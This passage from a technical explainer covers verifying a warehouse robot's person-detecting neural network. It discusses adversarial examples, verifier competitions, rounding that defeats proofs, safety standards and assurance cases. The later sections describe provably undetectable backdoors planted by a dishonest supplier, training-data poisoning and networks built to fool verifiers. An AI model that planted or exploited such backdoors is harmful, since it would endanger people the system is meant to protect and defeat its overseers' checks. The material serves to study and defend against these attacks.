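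A correct plan can still fail when machines execute it. Of the 88 silent training errors that Jiang and colleagues collected for a preliminary study, 12 percent came from hardware or its drivers and 8 percent from a compiler.

### Proven code with useless weights

The second property in the robot's table holds for all weights, so the team can retrain the network every month without proving anything about the C code again. But it also holds for a file in which every weight and constant is zero. Both scores are then 0 for every image, and the output is always $1/(1+1)$, or 0.5. The robot is allowed to drive on at 0.5, so it never stops for anyone. All three properties still hold, and the softmax function, the compiler and the threshold are correct.

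The proofs also still hold if the network was trained on wrong labels. A checksum, a short number computed from a file, can confirm that the weights on the robot are the ones the team tested, but not that the network detects people. To prove that it does, the team would need a first artefact that defines mathematically which images show a person within three metres. TS 61508-3-2 assumes that developers start from a formal specification of the safety requirements. They can write one in a line for the comparison with 0.5, but they have none for the images.

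## Defects in the learned function: adversarial examples, formal verification and backdoors

Nobody can define mathematically which images show a person within three metres, but engineers can define a weaker property, called local robustness, and try to prove it. If the warehouse robot stops for one image, it should also stop for every image that looks almost the same.

### Local robustness

Let $x^*$ be an image, written as a list of brightness values between 0 and 1, and let $f(x)$ be the network's output for an image $x$. The images close to $x^*$ are those in which no value differs from the original by more than a small number $\varepsilon$:

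$$D_\varepsilon(x^*) = \{x : |x_i - x^*_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

If the robot stops for $x^*$, the network is locally robust there when

$$f(x) > 0.5 \quad \text{for every } x \in D_\varepsilon(x^*)$$

An adversarial example is an image in $D_\varepsilon(x^*)$ for which this fails. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives a more general definition that allows many classes and other measures of distance. Researchers often set $\varepsilon$ between 1/255 and 8/255. Most image files store brightness in 256 levels, so a change of 1/255 is one level up or down, which nobody would notice.

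A computer can check local robustness because the definition doesn't mention people or aisles. For the same reason, a useless network can be locally robust. The network with all-zero weights, which satisfied every proof about the code, is locally robust everywhere. If a network misses the person in $x^*$ and is robust there, it also misses the person in all the similar images. The definition also leaves out some of the most common changes in a warehouse. When a person moves sideways by one pixel, values along the edge of the body can change from dark to light, which is far more than 8/255. No useful network can be robust at every image, because it has to change its answer somewhere near the three-metre line.

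Testing alone can't establish the property. If an image has 40,000 values and each can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are $3^{40{,}000}$ similar images, a number with about 19,000 digits.

### Why adversarial examples exist

Szegedy and colleagues first documented adversarial examples systematically in 2013. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), they found that even the best image classifiers of the time were vulnerable, and that the same altered image often misled networks with different architectures or training data. A programming mistake by one team is therefore an unlikely cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that researchers still don't agree on the cause. The cause matters here because each explanation places the fault in a different artefact.

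Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Suppose that near some image the robot's network computes a score $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$ and stops if the score is positive. An attacker who lowers $x_i$ by $\varepsilon$ where $w_i$ is positive, and raises it by $\varepsilon$ where $w_i$ is negative, changes the score by

$$\Delta s = -\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

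With 40,000 values, weights of size 0.01 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the score falls by 4. A score of 2 would become −2, lowering the output from 0.88 to 0.12. If the same changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.02. A network can therefore work well on images from a noisy camera and still fail on images altered by an attacker.

On this account the fault is in the design, as Zhang and Li assumed when they classified adversarial examples as intrinsic design faults. Every network made of nearly linear parts with many inputs would have it. An engineer could limit the sum of the weights' absolute values, but the network would then also respond less to real differences between images, such as a dark shape behind a pallet.

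Another explanation is that the data may contain faint patterns that together predict the label well but are easy to alter. Suppose 100 such patterns occur in the robot's images. Each has an average strength of 0.2 when a person is near and −0.2 when nobody is, with random variation of standard deviation 1. One pattern alone is little better than a guess, but the sum of all 100 averages 20 or −20 with a standard deviation of 10, so its sign is right 97.7 percent of the time. If the outline of a body is right only 90 percent of the time, training for accuracy will favour the faint patterns. An attacker who shifts each pattern by 0.4, well within its normal variation, reverses the averages, so the sign is right only 2.3 percent of the time.

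In this case the network has learned real patterns in its images, and the labels are correct. The fault is more plausibly in the specification, which didn't rule out using such patterns, than in the data that cont
ain them. This explanation also fits the finding that altered images mislead several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn the same patterns.

A third group of explanations comes from the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, summarise the result that a random point in $d$ dimensions is very likely to lie within a distance of order $\sqrt d$ of the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. For example, suppose a rule looks at images of 40,000 random black or white pixels and answers "person" if more than half are white. The number of white pixels is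 usually within a hundred or two of 20,000, so changing that many pixels, less than 1 percent of the image, is normally enough to change the answer. Rules that give both answers about equally often can't be much more robust. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns the type of network that the robot uses.

If this explanation holds for real photographs, no network can meet a requirement for robustness against larger changes. The fault is then in the specification, and the manufacturer should declare the network's sensitivity to such changes as a functional insufficiency. But the explanation may not hold, because photographs of warehouses are far from random pixels. People also give the original and the altered picture the same label, so at least one way of classifying photographs does resist these changes.

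A more recent possible explanation for adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. In a layer with two dimensions, three concepts can at best point in directions 120 degrees apart, so strengthening one by 1 weakens each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can use this interference to change an important concept by adjusting seemingly harmless ones. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues showed in artificial settings that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples.

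In toy models, Gorton and Lewis could change robustness by changing superposition, and vice versa. In ResNet18, an ordinary image network, they report only how changing robustness affects superposition, so superposition there could be a side effect of fragility. If superposition is the cause, the fault lies partly in the design, because the engineers chose each layer's width. Stevinson and colleagues present their explanation as a complement to the others, and several explanations may be true of the same network.

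### Bounding the output of a small network

To prove local robustness, a program has to cover all the images in $D_\varepsilon(x^*)$ at once. A network with two inputs is enough to show how:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Let $x_1$ lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. These are all the inputs within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0.2). Suppose the robot stops if $y$ is above 0.1.

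The simplest method, interval bound propagation, tracks ranges as the static analysis of the softmax function does. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies in [0.5, 0.9] and the difference $x_1-x_2$ in [0.1, 0.5]. Both are positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changes neither. The method therefore gives $y$ a lower bound of $0.5-0.5 = 0$ and an upper bound of $0.9-0.1 = 0.8$.

The true range is narrower. Because both sums are positive, $y = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The interval method is sound, since its range contains every value that $y$ can take, but it can't prove that $y$ stays above 0.1. Its lower bound of 0 requires $x_1$ to be 0.4 in $h_1$ and 0.6 in $h_2$. The method allows this impossible combination because it doesn't account for $h_1$ and $h_2$ depending on the same input.

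One remedy is to split the range of an input, bound each piece separately and combine the results. If the pieces of $x_1$ have width $w$, the combined range is $[0.2-w,\ 0.6+w]$.

| Method | Range for $y$ | Proves $y > 0.1$? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 0.8] | No |
| $x_1$ in two pieces | [0.1, 0.7] | No, only $y \ge 0.1$ |
| $x_1$ in four pieces | [0.15, 0.65] | Yes |
| $x_2$ in any number of pieces | [0, 0.8] | No |
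| Formulas instead of intervals | [0.2, 0.6] | Yes |

Splitting $x_2$ doesn't help, because in the piece that starts at $x_2=0.1$, $h_1$ can still be as low as 0.5 and $h_2$ as high as 0.5, however narrow the piece is. A verifier therefore needs a good rule for choosing what to split. It also can't split every input, because halving each of 40,000 inputs would give $2^{40{,}000}$ pieces.

For the last row of the table, the program carries forward the formulas $h_1 = x_1+x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1-x_2$, subtracts one from the other, and inserts numbers only after $x_1$ has cancelled out.

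This gets harder when a sum can be positive or negative. If $x_2$ can be as large as 0.5, the difference $z = x_1-x_2$ lies in [−0.1, 0.5], and no single linear formula describes $h_2 = \max(0, z)$. The program can instead use a straight line that is never below it:

$$h_2 \le \tfrac{5}{6}(z+0.1)$$

The line meets the true function at both ends of the range and lies above it in between. Inserting it gives

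$$y \ge (x_1+x_2) - \tfrac{5}{6}(x_1-x_2+0.1) = \tfrac{1}{6}x_1 + \tfrac{11}{6}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{12}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $x_1=0.4$ and $x_2=0.1$, where it is about 0.167. Interval bounds would still give 0. The true minimum is 0.2, and the program can find it by splitting on the neuron instead of an input. If $z$ is positive, $y = 2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. If $z$ is negative or zero, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.5.

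Researchers call this procedure branch and bound. The program first tries quick-to-compute bounds on the whole problem and splits it into cases only where those bounds fail. A verifier is *complete* if it proves every property that is true, and branch and bound can achieve this for networks like these, given enough time. But $k$ undecided neurons can lead to $2^k$ cases. Szász and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. In practice a verifier often runs out of time and returns "unknown", which is not evidence for or against a fault.

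### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In July 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The main track that year had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit, often a minute or two.

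| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Share solved | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those above with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, so its 46 percent measures how many of the problems are fairly easy. Agate, which is not in the table, had 955 answers marked wrong, partly because of a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

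A problem also counts as solved when the tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network violates the property being checked. The winner found 1,182 counterexamples, more than a third of its solved problems. The shares also depend on who chose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 sets, and for some of them it had removed the images that a basic method could already verify.

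The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 80 | 100% |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62% |
| Indoor robot's camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 100 | 99% |
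| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

The largest network did well partly because some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than $\max(0, z)$. Even the largest network is about a hundredth the size of a language model with 13 billion parameters.

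The indoor camera is the case closest to the warehouse robot. Its problems cover the pixel values that can result when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. At top speed the warehouse robot travels a hundredth of a millimetre in about seven millionths of a second, so proofs for such small movements give little assurance about a drive down an aisle.

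Proofs also cover only some of the images, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One of the competition's networks classifies 83.5 percent of small photographs correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and robust at $\varepsilon = 2/255$ for 66 percent of them. A similar network trained for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ classified 57 percent correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove 35 percent correct and robust. Robustness against larger changes came with a large loss of ordinary accuracy. A robot that missed four in ten people would be unsafe even if its network were proven robust.

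The number of wrong answers in the table is uncertain, because the organisers usually don't know the right ones. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a working counterexample, so a false proof counts as correct unless somebody finds an input that refutes it. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT got full marks, but the team that proposed the set had removed most images with known adversarial examples and warns that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. On another set, where other tools found eight counterexamples, the organisers marked seven of ACT's 72 answers wrong.

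Two sets of problems were designed to catch such mistakes. One translates logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 problems wrong. The other contains counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers out of 60 on that set, and the winner's only wrong answer was also there. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier itself.

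### Exact proofs and computers that round

The bounds for the small network assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after nearly every step. Rounding also caused problems when the competition checked counterexamples. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it with an input slightly outside the permitted range, and both could count as right. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly within the range. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

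Rounding can also invalidate a proof. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that a complete verifier had declared safe but on which the network's answer changed. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must either model rounding accurately or allow generously for it, both in its own calculations and in the network's.

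Many verifiers now round their bounds outwards, so that the range they report always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues showed that the deployed network's output can still fall outside this range, because the network doesn't compute the exact result either. Its output depends on the number format and on the order in which the processor adds numbers, and that order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of images in a batch. They call a verifier practically sound only if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce.

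To test this, they modified a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its behaviour depended on such details. With the same weights and images, one version was right on 98.11 percent of test images when a graphics processor handled them in batches of ten, but on only 0.11 percent when the same processor and library handled them one at a time. The team then ran eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the modified networks. All of them missed the versions that reacted to the number format and the hardest version based on the order of addition, although that last version never misbehaved in any of the environments the team tried.

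These networks were built to deceive, but in an ordinary network rounding errors are usually too small to invalidate a proof that has some margin. The proof that $y$ is at least 0.2 leaves a margin of 0.1 above the robot's threshold, while 32-bit rounding would change $y$ by less than a millionth. The danger is greatest when the margin is very small or when the network comes from somebody the buyer doesn't trust.

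Szász and colleagues describe conditions that would make a practically sound verifier possible, though they don't offer one. If the order of addition is fixed and known, interval bounds that follow the same order and rounding rules are sound for the deployed network. Whole-number arithmetic is another option, since its rounding errors are easier to bound. The robot's 8-bit network could benefit from this, provided its engineers verify the converted network and not the 32-bit original.

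### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone plants a backdoor deliberately, unlike adversarial examples, which arise unintentionally. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues considers a company that pays a supplier to train a network. A dishonest supplier can plant a backdoor in the network and keep a secret key to it. With the key, the supplier can make a small change to any input that causes the network to give the wrong answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish this network from one that an honest supplier would have delivered. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

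They proved two kinds of result, which differ in what the buyer can examine. In the first, the buyer can run the network on any inputs but doesn't look inside. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, a supplier can add an undetectable backdoor to a network trained by any method. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, and seeing some manipulated inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

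In the second kind of result, the buyer also has all the weights and the training data. This theorem covers only certain training methods, in which a single hidden layer has random weights and training adjusts the layer after it. It assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve, such as the problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that newer encryption systems rely on. The supplier follows the training method and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the right program on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor unless the buyer had also supplied or checked the random numbers.

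The theorem limits what an efficient and sound verifier can certify. Suppose a training method of this kind always produced robust networks. The verifier couldn't certify a network with a backdoor, because that network isn't robust. If it certified the honest networks, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So it would have to return "unknown" for almost all the honest networks as well. The argument doesn't apply to a verifier that takes exponential time, but such a verifier may never finish.

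The results show that some backdoors are undetectable, but many tests may still succeed in practice. A careless attacker, for example, may plant a backdoor that is easy to find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning training data, like those in the experiments with 250 documents, probably leave statistical traces. The stronger theorem also doesn't cover the robot's network, which has many layers, all of them adjusted in training.

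Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper doesn't examine how well an attacker could do without the key. For the construction based on lattice problems, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as the supplier's, so the key gives its owner no advantage.

Their own theorem covers deep networks and a stronger form of secrecy. The altered network is statistically so close to an unaltered one that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The theorem requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. This backdoor instead lets the supplier find, for any input, a different input that produces almost the same output.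 Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

This result makes the word "intrinsic" hard to apply. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, every network that meets their conditions contains such pairs of inputs, including the honestly trained ones. The altered network differs mainly in that somebody knows where a pair is. An assessor who examined only the weights would miss what makes it dangerous, which is a list of numbers on the supplier's computer.

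### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Further training may fail, because the 2022 paper proves that a supplier can rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps no longer change it. The paper also analyses smoothing, in which the buyer adds random noise to the input several times and averages the outputs. Two inputs then get nearly the same output if the distance between them is much smaller than the width of the noise, so a small manipulation has little effect. This works only if the buyer knows how large the manipulation can be. A supplier who knows the noise level can plan for a larger change, and too much noise makes the network useless.

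Smoothing also fails if the supplier has corrupted the network's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) therefore query the network far from the original input. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute $x+y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and has it add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three steps is wrong about 15 percent of the time, so the result is wrong at most about 45 percent of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right, without needing to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

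For a learned function, this requires that the true answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. If they are close to a linear function, the buyer can query the network at two random points on a line through the input and extrapolate. Suppose the input lies at position 0 on the line and the network gives 11 at position 4 and 15 at position 6. The value at 0 should be 3, whatever the network outputs there. The buyer repeats this on other lines and takes the median, so that a few corrupted points do not spoil the estimate. The paper proves similar results for polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. The network must also be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of labelled examples.

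The method magnifies ordinary errors. In the basic linear version, a final error of at most $\delta$ requires the network to be accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input values. For an image with 40,000 values, that is $\delta/800{,}000$. A refined version does better if the noise in the true labels is harmless. None of these guarantees applies to the robot, because whether a person is near is far from a linear function of pixel brightness, and nobody knows a simple pattern that it does follow.

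*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), by Christiano and colleagues, studies the conditions under which a defender can recognise a trigger as it is used. In their model, the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger. They proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class has an efficient defence. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works in general for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which includes practical neural networks.

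A simpler option for the robot's company is to discard the supplier's weights and retrain the network with its own random numbers, which it can do because the network is small and it owns 200,000 labelled images. This removes anything the supplier hid in the weights, but any poisoned images stay in the training data. If the same supplier also delivered that data, the new network may learn to ignore people next to a yellow square, as the old one did.

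## From separate checks to a claim of freedom from faults

Even after retraining the network itself, the robot's company has only separate results. The team may have checked 3,000 labels without finding an error, proved that the C code matches the layers, and measured a low miss rate on a test set. Each result concerns a different artefact and a different property. Before anyone calls the software free from faults, an assessor has to judge how strong each result is and whether the results together justify that claim.

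### Levels of rigour

The three levels of rigour in Annex C of IEC 61508-3 give a scale for the strength of each result. In the definitions reproduced by The 61508 Association, R1 needs few or no objective criteria, R2 needs objective criteria, and R3 needs systematic reasoning that the property holds. R3 doesn't always require a formal proof, because a design rule can also guarantee a property as long as developers follow it. For example, if only one routine in the robot's code can release the brake, a reviewer who has checked that routine knows that no other part of the program can set the robot moving.

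The suggested minimum rises with the SIL, from R1 at SIL 1 to the highest available level at SIL 4. According to the annex, developers may have to trade one property against another. For example, code that defensively checks every value is harder to understand.

The annex dates from 2010 and has no grades for newer methods such as confident learning. The grades in this table are an interpretation of the annex's definitions and do not come from any standard. An assessor could reasonably place several of them one level higher or lower.

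| Artefact | Check | Grade | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Confident learning, with people reviewing suspicious labels | R1 | Reviewers have corrected some of the errors |
| Data | Random sample of labels, with a limit set beforehand | R2 | The share of wrong labels is probably below the limit |
| Data | Automatic format check of every record | R3 | Every record has the right format |
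| Code | Watching the loss during training | R1 | Nothing obvious went wrong |
| Code | Comparison with an independent program, within a measured tolerance | R2 | The two programs agree on the inputs tried |
| Code | Proof about the generated C code | R3 | The code performs the calculation that the layers define |
| Learned function | Trial drives without a target | R1 | The robot stopped for the people it met |
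| Learned function | Search for adversarial examples | R1 | This search found none |
| Learned function | Independent test set with a target miss rate | R2 | The miss rate is probably below the target on similar images |
| Learned function | Proof of local robustness | R3 | No slightly altered version of the images checked changes the decision |

The R3 checks establish narrow properties, and none shows that the network detects people, because a proof would need a mathematical definition of a person within three metres. The highest level available for that property is R2, even at SIL 4.

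### Classes of AI technology

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. For Class II, those standards are not enough, but additional methods can achieve the necessary properties. For Class III, no known set of methods is sufficient.

The report combines these classes with a usage level. The robot's network is at level A1, because it is part of the safety function and its output leads to automatic decisions. Level A2 covers AI that makes no such decisions, for example in diagnostics. B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the function has to act. At level D, the AI has no effect on the function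 because engineers have separated the two. Existing risk-reduction methods are enough for any class at level D. At the other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for Class III. Only level D allows the AI to keep learning in service.

A product usually contains components of several classes. The library that multiplies the robot's weights by pixel values can be Class I, while a deep learning model is expected to be Class II or III, according to the report. Whether the model is Class II or III depends on whether the additional methods are good enough, which the robot's developers can't know until they have examined the evidence. The class is therefore partly a conclusion of the safety argument, although it is a starting point in the report's flowchart.

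Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, objects that the report describes AI systems too narrowly. Ladkin reads it as describing a model that stores knowledge and an algorithm that queries the model, for example to make a prediction. That description doesn't fit adaptive control, as in a NASA test aircraft whose neural network changed the commands to the control surfaces. The passage Ladkin quotes differs from the adopted text, which describes a model and its parameters, so part of the criticism may apply to an earlier draft. The robot's network fits both descriptions. Ladkin also notes that courts treat such documents as a guide to good practice, although they contain no binding requirements.

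### Techniques that carry over

Annex A of the technical report goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 in 19 tables and comments on each. Most of the comments say that the technique also applies to AI. The more useful entries distinguish general-purpose code from the model:

| Technique | General-purpose code | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult to apply |
| Tests that run every statement and branch | Applicable | Possible, but less informative |
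| Limits on the size of a module | Applicable | Engineers count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines |
| Formal proof | Possible for portions | Hardly possible for a whole application |
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable | Applicable, with a target probability and a carefully specified test set |
| Analysis of the impact of a change | Applicable | Applicable, and developers should plan for changes in advance |

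The C code for the robot's third layer shows why coverage is less informative for a network than for ordinary software. A single image runs every statement, and if one of the 64 sums is negative and another is positive, it also covers both outcomes of the comparison with zero. The team could then report 100 percent coverage after one image, whatever the weights were. Programmers of ordinary software write separate branches for separate situations, so running all the branches exercises much of the program's behaviour. The network uses the same few lines for a standing worker, a crouching one and an empty aisle.

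The annex recommends against stateless design for AI without giving a reason, which is odd because the robot's network is stateless and keeps no information from one image to the next. The entry on certified tools is more practical. Developers usually train networks with ready-made, uncertified software, but they can convert the trained network to run on a certified engine in the product. Certifying the engine doesn't remove faults that the training software put into the weights.

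### Fault models and failure analysis

The technical report also recommends fault models, which are simplified lists of the ways each part of a system can go wrong. One entry can cover many causes. For example, "image too dark" covers the night shift, a failing lamp and a dirty lens, and engineers can simulate all three by darkening pictures. They can draw up the list by applying guide words such as "none", "less" or "late" to each element. For machine learning, the elements include the data sets, the model, the learning process and the connections between the training work and the safety work.

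Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older technique in which engineers go through a design and record how each part could fail, what would follow and what would reveal it. A *process* FMEA does the same for the steps of a process, and the report recommends it for training. Part of one for the robot might look like this:

| Step | Possible mistake | Effect | Planned check | Gap in the check |
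|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling instruction | It mentions only people "standing or walking" | The network misses wheelchair users | A second annotator | Both annotators follow the instruction |
| Split into training and test sets | Near-identical frames land in both | The measured miss rate is too low | Search for identical files | Frames that differ slightly |
| Loss function | Missed people count once instead of ten times | The network misses more people | Code review | None, if the reviewer has the design document |
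| Conversion to 8 bits | The range of values is too small | The robot runs a different function from the one tested | Comparison of decisions | Changes in the scores that don't yet alter a decision |

The last column is the most useful because it shows where a mistake and the check for it depend on the same assumption. In the first row, for instance, the team could add a reviewer who works from the three-metre rule instead of the labelling instruction.

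The analysis can include only mistakes that somebody thinks of. It also covers how people built the network, so it has no row for a network that fails to detect one person in a thousand even though every development step went well. The report mentions a variant for classifiers, called classification FMEA, which covers perception itself.

### Standards in late 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

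The new Part 1 addresses AI under the name "software technology class". In the draft scope from BSI, the British standards body, the standard applies on its own to Class I software and together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 to Class II software. A developer can still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs software of any class. If the final text keeps this scope, the robot's developers will need both documents for a Class II network.

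IEC lists other changes to Part 3, including new requirements for offline software tools and for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something else. The new edition also distinguishes more clearly between a SIL and *systematic capability*, a grade for how well developers have guarded against systematic faults. Analog Devices notes that the guidance on rigour will use systematic capability. This is more accurate, because a safety function needs more than good development practice to reach its SIL. IEC has also revised the annex in Part 7 on proven-in-use evidence, with new explanations and examples.

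ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the subject matter of TR 5469 into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project record for Part 1, these requirements cover AI inside a safety function, AI that a conventional safety function keeps safe, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. BSI adds that the series applies to all types of AI, with details on machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists Part 3, which contains examples, as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The new edition of IEC 61508 may therefore appear before the series is finished.

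Some industries have their own documents. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. The August draft, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2024), has separate chapters on data and on architectural and development measures. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them and calls for "learning assurance", a development process that includes data management, training and verification of the trained model.

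The railway industry is more cautious. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* contains an April 2026 draft amendment to the European standard for railway software. Under the draft, developers must follow the normal SIL rules for the code that defines and trains a model. The draft also lists four challenges that nobody can yet be confident of solving: ensuring that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verifying the trained software, confirming that it has learned the right function, and dealing with adversarial attacks and the lack of causal reasoning in such systems.

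The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries. It states that its positions still apply to AI, including machine learning, but has no separate chapter on AI. A company that wants to use a network in a reactor's safety system would have to satisfy the same positions as for any other software. One is to agree with the regulator, at the start of the project, on what evidence the company will supply. The task force expects evidence about the product, the process that developers actually followed, and the competence of the staff.

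### An assurance case for the robot

An assurance case sets out how evidence supports a claim. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) build an assurance case from claims, arguments and evidence, working down from the safety of the whole system to its learned components. A short assurance case for the robot could begin with this claim: *the software of the stop function has no fault that makes the robot drive on when any part of a person is within three metres of its front, in warehouses that meet a stated description.* The description would include the lowest light level, the camera model and the kinds of clothing people wear.

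| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Data:** the labels follow the three-metre rule, and the images cover the stated conditions | Format checks, random samples from each important group, coverage of pairs of conditions, comparison with a laser scanner | Groups that nobody listed, mistakes that annotators and experts share |
| **Code:** the programs do what the design documents prescribe | Static analysis, comparison with independent programs, checks during training, proof about the C code | Bugs in training libraries, mistakes in the design documents |
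| **Learned function:** the network detects people in the stated conditions | Independent test set, search for adversarial examples, robustness proofs for selected images | Images unlike those tested, backdoors, rare combinations of conditions |
| **Integration:** the robot runs the tested network and stops in time | Checksum of the weights, tests on the converted network, braking tests | Interactions that appear only after long use |

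The 61508 Association's guidance calls for an independent person or department to assess a SIL 2 function. For SIL 3, it advises against a single independent person and calls for an independent department or organisation.

The weakest part of this case is the step from the first two sub-claims to the third. In ordinary software, a correct specification and a correct implementation give a correct program, but correct data and correct training code don't guarantee a correct network, because the network also has to generalise to images that nobody recorded. The third sub-claim therefore needs its own evidence.

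The other sub-claims still matter because the test of the network depends on them. If annotators gave wheelchair users the label 0 in the test set, the network would score well by missing them. A bug in the program that counts misses could also inflate the score. Evidence about data and code helps show that a good test result reflects the network's actual performance.

Even if an assessor accepts all the evidence in the table, every doubt in the last column remains, and any one of them could mean that the software has an undetected fault of the kind the top claim excludes.

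### From no faults to a bounded failure rate

Testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, accept that this limit also applies to learned models. Learning from examples is a form of induction, and an inductive conclusion can be false even if every example is right, so they conclude that some errors will always remain.

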